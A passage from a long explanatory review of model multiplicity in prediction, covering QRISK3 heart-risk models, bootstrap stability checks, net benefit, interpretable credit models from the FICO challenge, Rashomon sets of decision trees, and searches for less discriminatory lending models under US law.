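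Much of that difference is probably an error in the model without the date. The held-out patients came from the same years as the training data, so the test was a weak check of which model suits today's patients. QRISK's developers recalibrate it regularly, but Pate and colleagues argue that a large trend within the study period remains. If statins caused the decline, however, the lower risks would be correct only for a population that keeps taking them, which is a reason not to lower every score at once. Pate and colleagues found an even steeper decline, about 6% a year, among statin users. This suggests that other causes contributed, but they called for more research on the role of statins and on changes in record-keeping.

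Doctors can remove another source of variation by ordering a blood test when a patient has no recorded cholesterol ratio. Only 38% of women and 36% of men had a recorded ratio. When a measurement is missing, the QRISK calculator substitutes the average for the patient's age, sex and ethnicity, whereas model F used a plausible individual value.

### Differences between practices

In *Do population-level risk prediction models that use routinely collected health data*, Li, Sperrin and colleagues (2019) examined the practice where a patient is registered, a factor that QRISK3 leaves out. Across 392 practices with 3.6 million patients in total, the rate of new cardiovascular disease ranged from 0.4 to 1.3 cases per 100 patient-years. They kept each patient's QRISK3 score and added a term that raised or lowered the hazard for everyone at the same practice.

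On a logarithmic scale, the practice terms had a standard deviation of about 0.17. A term two standard deviations above average therefore multiplies a patient's hazard by about 1.4, and one two standard deviations below by about 0.7. For patients with a QRISK3 risk of 10%, the new risks mostly ranged from 7.2% to 13.7%. In 2,000 simulated datasets with no real differences between practices, the standard deviation was only about 0.01, so chance explains little of the spread.

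The two models performed almost equally well, with C statistics of 0.850 and 0.852. Their Brier scores, which average the squared error of the predicted risks, were both 0.067. Yet the new model predicted a risk of 10% or below for 24.4% of patients with a QRISK3 risk of 10.5–11.5%, and a risk above 10% for 19.7% of those with a QRISK3 risk of 8.5–9.5%.

It isn't clear that a doctor should use the practice term. A low rate may mean that a practice has unusually healthy patients, in which case the lower risks are better estimates. Or the practice may record diagnoses poorly, in which case the correction would deny some patients an offer because of poor records. The quality of records did vary. Body mass index was missing for 18.7% of patients at a practice near one end of the range and for 60.1% at a practice near the other.

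### Nineteen models and the patients who left

The third study, *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (Li, Sperrin and colleagues, BMJ, 2020), applied 19 techniques to data from 3.66 million patients at 391 practices. Twelve were families of machine learning models, such as random forests and neural networks from several software packages. The other seven were statistical models, including QRISK3 and the American Framingham score. All had C statistics of about 0.87.

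For patients with a QRISK3 risk of 9.5–10.5%, one random forest gave risks of 2.9–9.2%, a neural network gave 2.4–7.2% and a logistic regression gave 2.2–5.8%. All three ranges lie below 9.5%, so the differences from QRISK3 do not appear to be only random scatter around a shared average.

The main reason is that some patients change practices or die of other causes before the ten years are up, which statisticians call censoring. A Cox model counts each person only for the time under observation. Many common machine learning programs require a yes-or-no outcome for every patient, and here they counted anyone who left without a recorded diagnosis as free of disease for the full ten years.

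Suppose that 1,000 people each have a 10% risk, spread evenly over the decade, and half of them leave after two years. The records will show about 50 cases among those who stay and about 10 among the others before they leave, so a model that ignores censoring will estimate a risk of about 6%. If people of all kinds leave at similar rates, everyone's estimated risk shrinks by a similar proportion and their order stays the same, so the C statistic hardly changes. The average Brier scores were also similar, at about 0.03. The error became clear only when Li and colleagues compared the predictions with observed rates adjusted for censoring.

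Some of the disagreement between models in the study is therefore due to error rather than a tie between equally good models. Of 223,815 patients with a QRISK3 risk above 7.5%, 57.8% would move below that threshold under another model, but many would do so only because the other model underestimated risk. Underestimation can't explain moves in the opposite direction, which affected 13.6% of the 691,664 patients at or below 7.5%.

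Correcting for censoring would probably not have made the models agree. When Li and colleagues removed the patients who left early, the predicted risks changed but varied as much between models as before. Removing these patients is also a poor remedy, because it reduced the cohort to 0.45 million and left an older population. The same type of algorithm also gave individuals different risks in different software packages. Li and colleagues preferred survival models such as QRISK3, which handle censoring and whose workings a doctor can inspect.

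### The multiverse of possible models

The Manchester studies varied the developers' decisions, while Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, kept those decisions fixed and examined the effect of sampling different patients. Any dataset is one sample from a larger population, and another sample of the same size would have produced a different model. They call the collection of possible models a multiverse. If a patient's estimated risk varies widely across these models, the published figure depends heavily on which patients happened to be sampled.

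A developer has only one dataset but can imitate the others by bootstrapping, the resampling method that Cooper and colleagues applied to rearrest predictions. Riley and colleagues recommend seven steps:

1. Use the finished model to estimate the risk of every patient in the original data.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size from those patients, with repeats allowed.
3. Build a new model on this sample by repeating the entire original procedure, including the selection of risk factors, the tuning and the treatment of missing values.
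4. Use the new model to estimate the risk of every patient in the original data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are at least 200 new models.
6. Store each patient's original estimate together with all the new ones.
7. Plot the new estimates against the original and calculate how far they typically move.

The summary measure in the last step is the mean absolute prediction error (MAPE). If pᵢ is the original estimate for patient i, and pᵦᵢ is the estimate from the bootstrap model numbered b out of B, then

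MAPE for patient i = (1/B) Σ |pᵦᵢ − pᵢ|

Riley and colleagues tried this on data from a trial of heart attack treatments, predicting death within 30 days from eight risk factors. They fitted one logistic regression to all 40,830 patients and another to a random 500. They then made 500 bootstrap models for the full data and did the same for the small sample.

| | All patients | Random 500 |
|---|---|---|
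| Deaths | 2,851 | 35 |
| C statistic of the original model | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Bootstrap estimates for a patient with an original risk of 20% | 15–25% | about 0–80% |
| Average MAPE, in percentage points | 0.28 | 2.3 |
| Largest MAPE, in percentage points | 2.7 | 14 |

Choosing by the C statistic would have meant picking the model developed from 500 patients. The statistic also looked stable, staying between 0.77 and 0.82 for 95% of the small-sample bootstrap models, even though risk estimates for individual patients varied across most of the possible range. Some patients whose risk was 20% under the original small-sample model had a 15–20% chance of falling below a 10% treatment threshold under another model.

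Researchers can also use the check to choose a method. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, trained random forests on 752 patients from the same trial. With the software's default settings, the average MAPE was 4.7 percentage points. Limiting each tree to three levels of questions reduced it to 1.9, about the same as for logistic regression. Riley and colleagues advise choosing the more stable of two models when their C statistics and clinical usefulness are similar.

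Stability alone is not enough, since a model that gave every patient the average risk would be almost perfectly stable. The bootstrap also repeats the developer's choices, so it can't show how predictions would have differed under other reasonable choices. QRISK3 was developed on data from millions of patients and would very likely pass a bootstrap stability check, but the Manchester results would still hold.

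Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, compared the two sources of variation directly. They trained models to estimate whether an ovarian tumor was malignant and applied them to the same 100 patients in Leuven, Belgium. They varied the type of model and its settings (33 versions), the definitions of measurements and handling of missing data (6), and the hospital that supplied the training data (3). Training each of the 594 combinations on 100 different samples produced 59,400 models.

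When only the sample changed, increasing its size from 400 to 10,000 patients reduced the average spread of a patient's estimates from 22 percentage points to 4. The share of models that put a patient on the opposite side of a 10% threshold from the majority fell from 6% to 1%. When everything varied, the spread was still 39 points with 10,000 patients, and the share of models on the opposite side fell only from 12% to 11%. Some of these differences may again be error, because a model trained in Rome or Malmö may not suit patients in Leuven. The larger training sets were also synthetic. Even so, more data of the same kind can't resolve differences between models that come from the developers' choices.

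### Calibration and net benefit

Medical statisticians want a model to be well calibrated because doctors compare its predicted risks with a fixed threshold. Halving everyone's predicted risk would leave the C statistic unchanged, but most people who are now offered a statin would no longer be offered one. Comparing predicted and observed rates would reveal the error, as it did for the models that ignored censoring.

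But two well-calibrated models can give different risks for every person. Suppose that half of a group has a family history of heart disease and a 15% risk, and the other half has a 5% risk. A model that ignores family history predicts 10% for everyone, and 10% of the group falls ill. A model that includes it predicts 15% for the first half and 5% for the second, which also matches how many fall ill. As Barreñada and colleagues point out, a predicted risk describes a group of people who share the chosen risk factors, and each person belongs to many such groups. Calibration therefore can't establish one true risk for an individual.

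Net benefit measures how useful a model's predictions are for a particular decision. A doctor who treats at a risk of t accepts some unnecessary treatment in return for each case caught. At a threshold of 10%, treating ten people means treating nine who would have stayed well for every one who would not. One unnecessary treatment therefore counts as a ninth as bad as a missed case, and in general the weight is t/(1 − t). For n patients,

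net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × t/(1 − t)

Imagine 1,000 patients, 100 of whom will develop heart disease, and two models that a doctor uses with a 10% threshold.

| Policy | True positives | False positives | Accuracy | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| Treat everyone | 100 | 900 | 10% | 0.100 − 0.900/9 = 0 |
| Model X | 40 | 20 | 92% | 0.040 − 0.020/9 = 0.038 |
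| Model Y | 70 | 180 | 79% | 0.070 − 0.180/9 = 0.050 |

Model X is 13 percentage points more accurate, but model Y is more useful. Per 1,000 patients, model Y finds 30 more of the people who will fall ill but leads to 160 more unnecessary treatments, which count as much as about 18 missed cases. The net benefit is equivalent to finding about 12 more cases with no extra unnecessary treatment. If the drug had worse side effects and doctors treated only patients with a risk above about 16%, model X would be more useful, even with the same predictions from both models.

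Net benefit is a better criterion than accuracy for this decision because it gives the two errors explicit relative weights, but it doesn't resolve every tie. In the study of practices, QRISK3 and the model with practice terms both had a net benefit of about three cases per 100 patients at the 10% threshold, although they would have led to offers to partly different groups of patients.

### Can unstable risks support good decisions?

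Barreñada and colleagues argue that a model's usefulness across the population is enough to justify using it. Two areas that adopted different models with the same net benefit would prevent about the same amount of disease, though not in exactly the same people. They see no need for skepticism about such models as long as doctors treat the risks as rough information and don't let them dictate care.

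The mathematics of net benefit partly supports them. Treating a person whose risk is p adds p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) to net benefit, where t is the treatment threshold. This simplifies to (p − t)/(1 − t), which is zero when the risk equals the threshold. With a threshold of 10%, a patient whose true risk is 10.5% loses very little by not being offered treatment, but one whose true risk is 16% loses about 12 times as much. The small shifts that move most people across the threshold therefore do the least harm, but the widest ranges that Pate and colleagues found are large enough to matter.

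Riley and Collins also found a case where a model stayed useful even though its risk estimates were unstable. They built the model on 300 heart attack patients. For someone whose risk of death it put at 50%, its bootstrap versions gave estimates from 10% to 80%. Yet every version had a positive net benefit at thresholds up to 20%. This is less impressive below 7%, the overall death rate, because treating everyone would also have a positive net benefit there. At thresholds of 30–50%, some versions did more harm than good.

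Li and colleagues took a different view in the BMJ, arguing that a risk model should have to give consistent results for a particular patient, as a blood pressure monitor does. The comparison is imperfect, because a monitor measures a value that exists independently of it, while a patient's risk depends on which facts the model uses. But a patient deciding whether to take a pill for years has good reason to ask whether another respectable model would have led to different advice.

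Recent work has focused on telling people about the uncertainty. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (BMJ, 2025), Riley, Collins and colleagues recommended that models indicate how uncertain their predictions are, while acknowledging that other researchers disagree. They gave the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The fitted equation put his risk at 5.1%, but the average across bootstrap models was 4.7%, so he would have the biopsy under the first estimate but not the second. A patient representative told them that it was "ethically mandatory" to make patients aware of the uncertainty. The researchers nonetheless advised against presenting it in every consultation, because some patients find even a single risk hard to interpret and others don't want to know more.

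How much uncertainty is acceptable in a risk estimate depends on where the treatment threshold lies. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* illustrates this with statins, using a threshold of 10%. A range of 30% to 95% may be harmless because every value in it supports treatment, while a range of 5% to 30% may be too wide because it includes the threshold.

NICE has kept that threshold, and its quality standard is still for doctors to prescribe a statin or another lipid-lowering treatment for adults with a risk of 10% or more (*Cardiovascular risk assessment and lipid modification*, 2025). In October 2025, NICE also removed its reference to the online QRISK3 calculator because health professionals should not use that version for direct patient care (*Update information*, 2023).

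NICE's committee found statins cost-effective for people with risks below 10% too, but only about half of the people at 10% or more were taking lipid-lowering drugs, and it expected to prevent more disease by reaching the rest than by treating people at lower risk. Under the guideline, doctors therefore shouldn't rule out a statin just because a score is below 10%, if the patient wants one or the score may be too low. That rule is less help to people whose scores are too high, who depend on the discussion of benefits and risks that should come before any prescription.

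## Simple and complex models for credit applications

US law requires lenders to tell applicants why they were turned down. Many lenders still use black boxes, which are models that are secret or too complicated for a person to follow. A common defense of these models is that a simple model would make more mistakes. The results of a 2018 competition weakened that defense for one type of loan, and researchers have since used them to argue that lenders should choose a simple model whenever one is about as accurate as the alternatives.

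### The FICO challenge

FICO, the company behind the main US credit score, released about 10,000 anonymized applications for home equity lines of credit, which let homeowners borrow against the value of their homes. Each record had 23 features from credit bureau files. Entrants had to predict whether the borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years of opening the account. They also had to explain their model as a whole and its individual predictions. About half the borrowers fell behind, so the data seem to come from an unusually risky group.

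In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) described the transparent model that they and Rudin entered. They used cross-validation to compare it with other methods, once with the original features and once after converting them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the average account was less than 48 months old. XGBoost is a popular method that combines many decision trees.

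| Model | Accuracy, yes-or-no features | Accuracy, original features | AUC, yes-or-no features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent model | 73.8% | – | 0.806 |
| XGBoost | 73.2% | 70.9% | 0.800 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 69.9% | 0.801 |
| Two-layer neural network | 73.1% | 68.4% | 0.800 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% | 67.4% | 0.792 |
| Random forest | 69.7% | 67.9% | 0.757 |

The transparent model was only 0.6 points more accurate than XGBoost, and its accuracy had a standard deviation of 2 points across the ten test folds. The results are good evidence that using a transparent model did not reduce accuracy on these data, but not that the transparent model was better. Preparing the features raised XGBoost's accuracy by 2.3 points, which was a larger difference than the type of model made.

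The Inclusive Design Research Centre's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI* says the goal of the FICO challenge was to build a black box and explain it, and that one team broke the rules by entering a transparent model. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), the team's first account of its model, says more cautiously that FICO did not necessarily ask for a model that people could understand as a whole, and might have preferred to keep such a model secret for business reasons.

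The winning entry, from IBM, was also transparent. According to *AI Explainability 360* (2021), it consisted of two rules with three conditions each and was 72% accurate, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. FICO showed data scientists the explanations and asked them to work out the model's predictions. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) objected that an entry could do well at a task like this just by predicting accurately, without a good explanation.

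IBM's rules show that extreme simplicity can make a model perform worse. A two-percentage-point loss of accuracy means 200 more mistakes per 10,000 applications. When Chen and colleagues tested the method behind the rules, its AUC was 0.621, so it ranked borrowers much worse than their own model did. Ranking matters to a lender that sets interest rates or credit limits according to risk.

### A model built from smaller ones

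The model that Chen and colleagues entered sorts the 23 features into ten groups, such as late payments or length of credit history. Each group has its own small model, which adds up points. One of them uses the external risk estimate, a summary score on which higher values mean lower risk. It adds 0.782 points if the score is below 64, another 0.748 if below 71, 0.595 if below 76 and 0.768 if below 81, then subtracts 1.094. A borrower with a score of 33 gets all four additions, for a total of 1.799 points, while one with a score of 78 gets only the last, for −0.326.

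None of the additions can be negative, so a worse score never lowers the predicted risk. Lenders need this kind of direction constraint, which the Catalan prison models also had, because a refusal that penalized someone for a longer credit history would be hard to justify. Each small model converts its points into a probability of default, rₖ, and the full model combines the ten probabilities:

predicted risk = σ(b + α₁r₁ + … + α₁₀r₁₀), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

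The weights α₁ to α₁₀ can't be negative either. Anyone with the published points and weights can trace a prediction back to the borrower's record.

### Why a simple model may exist

The restrictions that keep a model simple often make it harder to find than a complex one, so a developer would like to know in advance whether the search is worthwhile. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, proposed using the size of the Rashomon set as a guide. They measured it with the Rashomon ratio, the fraction of all models under consideration that belong to the set.

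To see why a high ratio helps, suppose that a share q of all complex models are good and that m of these models happen to be simple. If the simple models were a random sample, the probability that at least one of them was good would be

1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

With 100,000 simple models, a ratio of just 0.0053% would make this probability about 99.5%.

Real ratios are far smaller. Semenova, Rudin and Parr estimated them for decision trees with seven levels of questions on 38 datasets, and even the large ones were around 10⁻³⁷%. At that ratio, the random-sample argument would need about 5 × 10³⁹ simple models, so it can't explain why good simple models are found in practice.

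Their other argument is more realistic. Suppose that every good complex model has a simple model close to it, meaning one that makes nearly the same predictions. If the Rashomon set contains many good models that are far apart, each has a different simple model close to it, and those simple models are also nearly as accurate. The argument depends mostly on the assumption that these close simple models exist. That is plausible when a shallow tree can approximate a deeper one, but there may be no small tree close to a network that recognizes faces.

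On the datasets with the largest ratios, five standard methods, from logistic regression to random forests, came within about five percentage points of one another in training accuracy. Semenova, Rudin and Parr therefore suggest an easy check, which is to run several different methods and look for a simple model if they perform about equally well. For a lender, however, a five-point difference in accuracy is large.

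### What noise adds

Loan defaults depend partly on events that an application can't reveal, such as a later illness or layoff. Semenova and colleagues showed that this randomness increases the variance of a model's errors, which leads analysts to choose simpler models. If a model errs on a share e of cases, that variance is e(1 − e). Randomly flipping 20% of outcomes raises a 10% error rate to 26% and the variance from 0.09 to 0.19. When the researchers added noise to four real datasets, cross-validation selected shallower decision trees.

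Noise can also enlarge the Rashomon set when the developer keeps the same type of model. Semenova and colleagues found that pattern diversity tends to increase with noise. Pattern diversity is the average share of cases on which two different sets of predictions from the Rashomon set disagree.

The case for simplicity is weaker with more data, because the effect of a complex model's extra variance shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases. A bank with millions of records might be able to learn distinctions that are too fine to learn from the 10,000 FICO records.

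### Listing every good tree

A developer who wants to choose among simple models first has to find them. There are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ decision trees with up to four levels of questions and 20 yes-or-no features, too many to check one at a time. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, found a way to list all the good ones without checking the rest. They scored each tree by

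score = error rate + λ × number of leaves

A leaf is an endpoint of the tree, where it makes a prediction, and λ is a penalty that favors small trees. Their method, TreeFARMS, has four main steps:

1. Find the tree with the lowest score and set a limit slightly above it, such as 5% higher.
2. Build trees one question at a time. For each unfinished tree, calculate the lowest score it could reach if its unfinished branches made as few mistakes as possible.
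3. If even that score is above the limit, discard the unfinished tree along with every tree that could grow from it.
4. Store the surviving branches once and reuse them wherever they occur.

For example, suppose the best tree has five leaves and misclassifies 28% of cases. With λ at 0.01, its score is 0.33 and the limit is 0.3465. If an unfinished tree already has five leaves and its finished branches misclassify 30% of all cases, it can't score below 0.35, so the search drops it. Some mistakes are unavoidable even in unfinished branches, because people with identical features can have different outcomes. Counting these mistakes lets the search discard more trees.

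Retraining ordinary methods on different samples finds only a tiny part of the list. On a small artificial dataset, retraining produced about 20,000 different trees, many of them not good enough for the list, while TreeFARMS found about 100 million good ones.

TreeFARMS often runs out of memory on larger problems. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) introduced another exact method. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) introduced PRAXIS, which is faster but isn't guaranteed to find the complete set of trees. It quickly completes each unfinished tree and discards the unfinished tree if the completed one scores too badly. On 2,502 FICO records, PRAXIS found essentially the whole set of trees with up to five levels in 0.38 seconds, while SORTeD took 52 seconds and TreeFARMS did not finish.

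These methods usually require developers to reduce numbers such as account age to a few yes-or-no questions, but a tree that looks optimal with one set of cut-offs may be worse than a tree that uses different ones. *ArborEnum* (2026) can list trees that split a numerical feature at any point.

### Choosing from the list

Once the list exists, a developer can check each tree against a new requirement without training another model. A loan officer might reject a tree that penalizes a longer credit history or asks for information that staff can't verify. Rudin and colleagues argue that experts often recognize such flaws only when they see a model, so they can't state every requirement in advance. The interactive tool TimberTrek lets users browse the good trees and has displayed 1,365 of them for the ProPublica rearrest data.

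The developer can also use the list to find trees with good balanced accuracy. A model's error rate is never more than its balanced error multiplied by twice the share of the larger outcome group, so the list will contain every such tree if the developer sets the limit high enough. In one of the datasets that Xin and colleagues studied, the most accurate tree predicted the same outcome for everyone, while a tree with six leaves had the highest balanced accuracy.

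Preferring simple models does not always settle the choice between equally accurate ones. On the ProPublica data, Xin and colleagues counted about 10¹² trees that scored within 15% of the best, using a score that included a small penalty on leaves. There are also several kinds of simple model. For the FICO data, Rudin and colleagues presented a tree with seven leaves and a point system with 11 features, both about 72% accurate. Two models that are each wrong about 28% of applicants could disagree about as many as 56% of them, so a lender still needs a reason to prefer one model.

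### Conflicting reasons for a refusal

Equally good models can rely on quite different features. Rudin and colleagues measured how much a model relied on a feature by shuffling that feature's values among the applicants in the FICO data and recording how much the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, increased. The support vector machine in the table separates the two outcomes with a curved boundary. Credit use, also in the table, is the share of available revolving credit, such as a credit card limit, that the applicant has used.

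| Model | Shuffling the external risk estimate | Shuffling recent credit inquiries | Shuffling credit use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | +18% | +1% | +3% |
| Support vector machine | +15% | +1% | +12% |
| Logistic regression | +2% | +2% | +23% |
| Chen and colleagues' model | +1% | +8% | 0% |

Credit use had the most influence in logistic regression and none in the model that Chen and colleagues built, although the two models differed in accuracy by less than one point. One likely reason is that the features overlap, so a model can get similar information from other parts of the record.

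Two lenders with equally accurate models could therefore give an applicant different reasons for denying credit. One might cite heavy credit card use and the other too many recent inquiries. Each reason could accurately describe how that lender's model works, but paying down the card might help only with the first lender.

Black boxes also require someone to construct an explanation after the prediction. Rudin and colleagues warn that the factors it lists may not be the ones that determined the result, or may be too vague to use. Chen and colleagues give the example of a credit-score notice that lists a consumer's low credit use as a strength and having fewer than five accounts as a risk. The consumer can't tell whether opening another account would help. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that developers should build understandable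 models instead of explaining black boxes afterwards.

Chen and colleagues can take the reasons for a prediction directly from their own model's calculation. They pick the two feature groups that add most to the predicted risk, then the two largest factors in each. For an applicant with a predicted risk of 95.2%, this gave two factors about late payments and two about average account age (48 months or less, and 69 months or less). These reasons are faithful to the model, but the two about account age repeat the same fact, and another good model might have given different reasons.

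A list of good trees can show which features all of them rely on. Xin and colleagues calculated each feature's importance in every good tree and reported the lowest and highest values. In a survey about coupons for bars, features recording how often people went to bars were the most important in all the good trees. In the ProPublica data, features based on prior offenses were very important to some good trees. If a feature's lowest value is close to zero, at least one good tree barely uses it, so a lender shouldn't claim that any accurate model would need it. However, the range covers only small trees, not other types of model.

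### Where complex models win

Rudin and colleagues accept that neural networks perform best on images and text, where they can exploit the structure of the data. They also expect simpler models to be less accurate when a complicated rule determines the outcome with little noise, or when someone builds them to imitate an existing black box. They note that large differences between methods are uncommon in tabular data, so researchers had to assemble a special collection of hard datasets. Such datasets exist, though, so a lender can't assume that a simple model will be as accurate as a complex one on its own data.

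Results from criminal justice mostly agree with those from the FICO data. Rudin and colleagues cite several studies in which simple scoring systems predicted reoffending as well as complex methods did. In the 2026 Catalan study, a whole-number scoring system came within one point of CatBoost's balanced accuracy.

The comparison also depends on how well the developer builds the simple model. CART, a tree-building method from the 1980s, picks one question at a time and never revises its earlier choices. Xin and colleagues found that it rarely produced a tree good enough for their list, even after many attempts. A developer who compares a black box only with CART may conclude that simple models are less accurate when the real problem is CART's weak search. Rudin and colleagues recommend measuring the accuracy of black boxes first and then trying to match it with modern methods for simple models.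 A lender can then see how much accuracy, if any, it would lose by choosing the simple model.

### When simplicity creates inequity

In *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2019), Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan argued that a simple model can harm disadvantaged groups. They called a model simple if it treats people alike even though their features and true risks differ. In their mathematical setting, people with the same features have the same risk whatever their group, but fewer people in the disadvantaged group have strong features. They proved that for every simple model there is a more complex one that makes better decisions overall and selects more people from the disadvantaged group. They also proved that simplification creates an incentive to use group membership against that group.

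Suppose that 200 people apply for a loan, 100 from an advantaged group and 100 from a disadvantaged group. Strong applicants have a 90% chance of repaying and weak ones have a 50% chance. The advantaged group has 60 strong applicants and the disadvantaged group has 30. A model that can't tell strong applicants from weak ones predicts the average chance, 68%, for everyone. But the average is 74% in the advantaged group and 62% in the disadvantaged group, so the lender could predict better by using group membership. If the model could tell strong applicants from weak ones, using group membership would not improve its predictions.

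Suppose the lender has money for 30 loans. If it chooses applicants at random, about 15 loans go to the disadvantaged group and 68% of borrowers repay. If it picks the 30 strong applicants in that group, all 30 loans go to the group and 90% of borrowers repay. A model that identifies all 90 strong applicants without regard to group also achieves 90% repayment but gives the disadvantaged group only about ten loans. A more detailed model therefore doesn't automatically help the group. The model that increased both repayment and the group's share of loans had to use group membership, which US lending law generally forbids when the groups are defined by race or sex.

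The proofs also assume that the true risk for each combination of features is known. A lender has to estimate these risks from noisy records, and on the FICO data the complex models were no more accurate overall than the simple ones. But a small group has little effect on overall accuracy, so before choosing a simple model, the lender should check whether a more detailed one separates strong applicants from weak ones within the groups that the simple model treats alike.

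### Attacks and privacy

Simplicity also affects security. A small tree reveals little about its training data because it has few parts that the data could have shaped. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the information a tree can reveal grows at most in proportion to its number of leaves times the logarithm of the number of features.

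Having few parts also makes a simple model easier to fool. Hsu and colleagues studied lists of rules that each test one yes-or-no feature. They proved that when both outcomes are common, changing a single feature in each case can greatly increase the error rate. In lending, an applicant who knew the rules might get approved by misreporting one fact.

A lender that discovers such an attack could switch to another good model. A near-copy of the first model would offer little protection, because the two models' error rates on the altered applications can differ by at most the share of those applications they classify differently. When Hsu and colleagues attacked the best tree in a Rashomon set, the good trees that disagreed with it most usually remained the most accurate.

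However, disclosing several models can reveal more about the training data than disclosing one. Hsu and colleagues trained trees on 100 records and gave up to 200 of the trees to a program that tries to reconstruct the training data. The reconstructions became more accurate as the program received more trees, and dissimilar trees revealed more than similar ones. A lender that published its whole list of good models to prove that it had chosen fairly could therefore expose information about past applicants. Because the experiment used so few records, it doesn't establish how much a list based on thousands of applications would reveal.

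Hsu and colleagues distinguish this kind of leak from one that reveals whether a particular person was in the data. If two datasets of n records differ in K of them, every model in one dataset's Rashomon set also belongs to the other's once the other's tolerance is raised by 2K/n. For one changed record in 10,000, the increase is 0.02 percentage points, so the list would look almost the same with or without any one applicant.

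## Searching for less discriminatory lending models

Equally accurate credit models can approve different shares of women and men, or of Black and white applicants. A lender that chooses a model on accuracy alone may therefore reject more people from one group than its business requires. US discrimination law has long given rejected applicants a way to challenge such models, and research on multiplicity has strengthened their case. In 2026, however, the main federal regulator of consumer credit stopped recognizing that kind of challenge.

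### Disparate impact

A lender commits disparate treatment if it bases a decision on a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means that a rule makes no mention of the characteristic but still harms one group more than another without enough justification. Credit models seldom use race or sex as an input, so challenges to them mostly concern disparate impact. A case has three steps:

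1. The applicant shows a disparity, usually a gap in approval rates between groups.
2. The lender shows that the model serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting default.
3. The applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, which would meet the same need with a smaller gap.

Under federal law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers all credit, and the Fair Housing Act covers mortgages. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, note that courts have rarely reached the third step and that regulators' cases usually settle before it. The standard is therefore vague. According to *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), some courts and regulators have wanted an alternative to be "equally effective", while others have accepted one that is only approximately so.

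### The argument for a duty to search

Several models can predict default equally well, so a lender can't defend a gap in approval rates between groups by saying that it chose the one best model. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) explains that having several equally accurate models makes some outcomes arbitrary but also lets developers choose a fairer one.

*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke et al., 2024) turned this into a legal argument. Some equally accurate models will have smaller gaps than others, and a developer who never measures the gap is unlikely to find one by luck. If a reasonable search would have found an equally good model with a smaller gap, the lender's model is hardly "necessary". Black and colleagues therefore want the lender to prove, at the second step, that it made such a search.

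They place this duty on lenders because a lender already compares many candidate models and has the data to measure their gaps, while a rejected applicant usually has neither the model nor the data. The lender would have to collect or estimate applicants' group membership, test its models before and during use, try changes to them, and adopt any good alternative it found. It would not have to find the least discriminatory model possible.

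Scherer and others drew a different conclusion from multiplicity in 2019, arguing that an employer should be liable only for an alternative it had considered and rejected, since nobody can be sure of finding the best one. This rule would protect companies from being judged against models they didn't know about, but it would also give them a reason not to look for alternatives.

### How small the gap can be

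Suppose that 1,000 people apply for loans, 500 from each of two groups, and that 80% of the first group and 60% of the second would repay. A perfect model approves 400 people in the first group and 300 in the second. To equalize the approval rates, a model would have to make at least 100 mistakes, by refusing good borrowers in the first group or approving bad ones in the second. Equal approval rates are therefore possible at any accuracy up to 90%.

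*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) proves a general version of this result, with weights for the two kinds of error. It concludes that, because few real models are accurate enough to reach the ceiling, a lender can't defend a gap just by saying that accuracy and equality must conflict. But the result assumes that someone can choose which applicants to misclassify, which may require knowing who will repay, and a lender knows only what is in the application.

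Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, came closer to the lender's position by starting from each applicant's estimated probability p of a good outcome. The most accurate policy approves everyone with a probability above 50%. Reversing one of its decisions adds

expected extra errors = |2p − 1|

Refusing an applicant with a 45% chance of repaying is a mistake 45% of the time, and approving them is a mistake 55% of the time, so approval adds 0.10 expected errors. If two groups of 500 applicants have a ten-point gap in approval rates, a lender could close it by approving 50 such applicants from the group with the lower rate. That would add five expected errors per 1,000 applicants, lowering expected accuracy by half a percentage point.

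Dai and colleagues searched three datasets for the set of reversals that lost the least accuracy. They could remove the whole gap while losing less than half a point of accuracy in German Credit, a set of 1,000 credit records, and in a large health dataset. In Adult, census data used to predict income, they lost just over two points.

These figures are upper limits on what a search could achieve. Dai and colleagues allowed any combination of decisions, including many that no ordinary training method would produce, and they treated the estimated probabilities as correct. Their method also uses group membership to pick whose decision to reverse, and legal scholars disagree about how far a lender may do that. Training models for accuracy alone and comparing their gaps afterwards avoids this problem but had mixed results. In German Credit, with a two-point tolerance, the fairest of 40 randomly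 drawn models had an expected gap 46% smaller than the most accurate model's. In the health data, random draws achieved little unless Dai and colleagues restricted them to logistic regressions.

Removing the gap also changes decisions about some people more often than others. In German Credit, the most efficient solution reversed the decisions for 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men, partly because there were fewer women, so each reversal moved their average more. Dai and colleagues regard this as unequal exposure to arbitrary decisions. However, in the group with the lower approval rate, their method reverses only refusals, so the people most exposed in that group are the ones who gain.

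### A search under a lender's constraints

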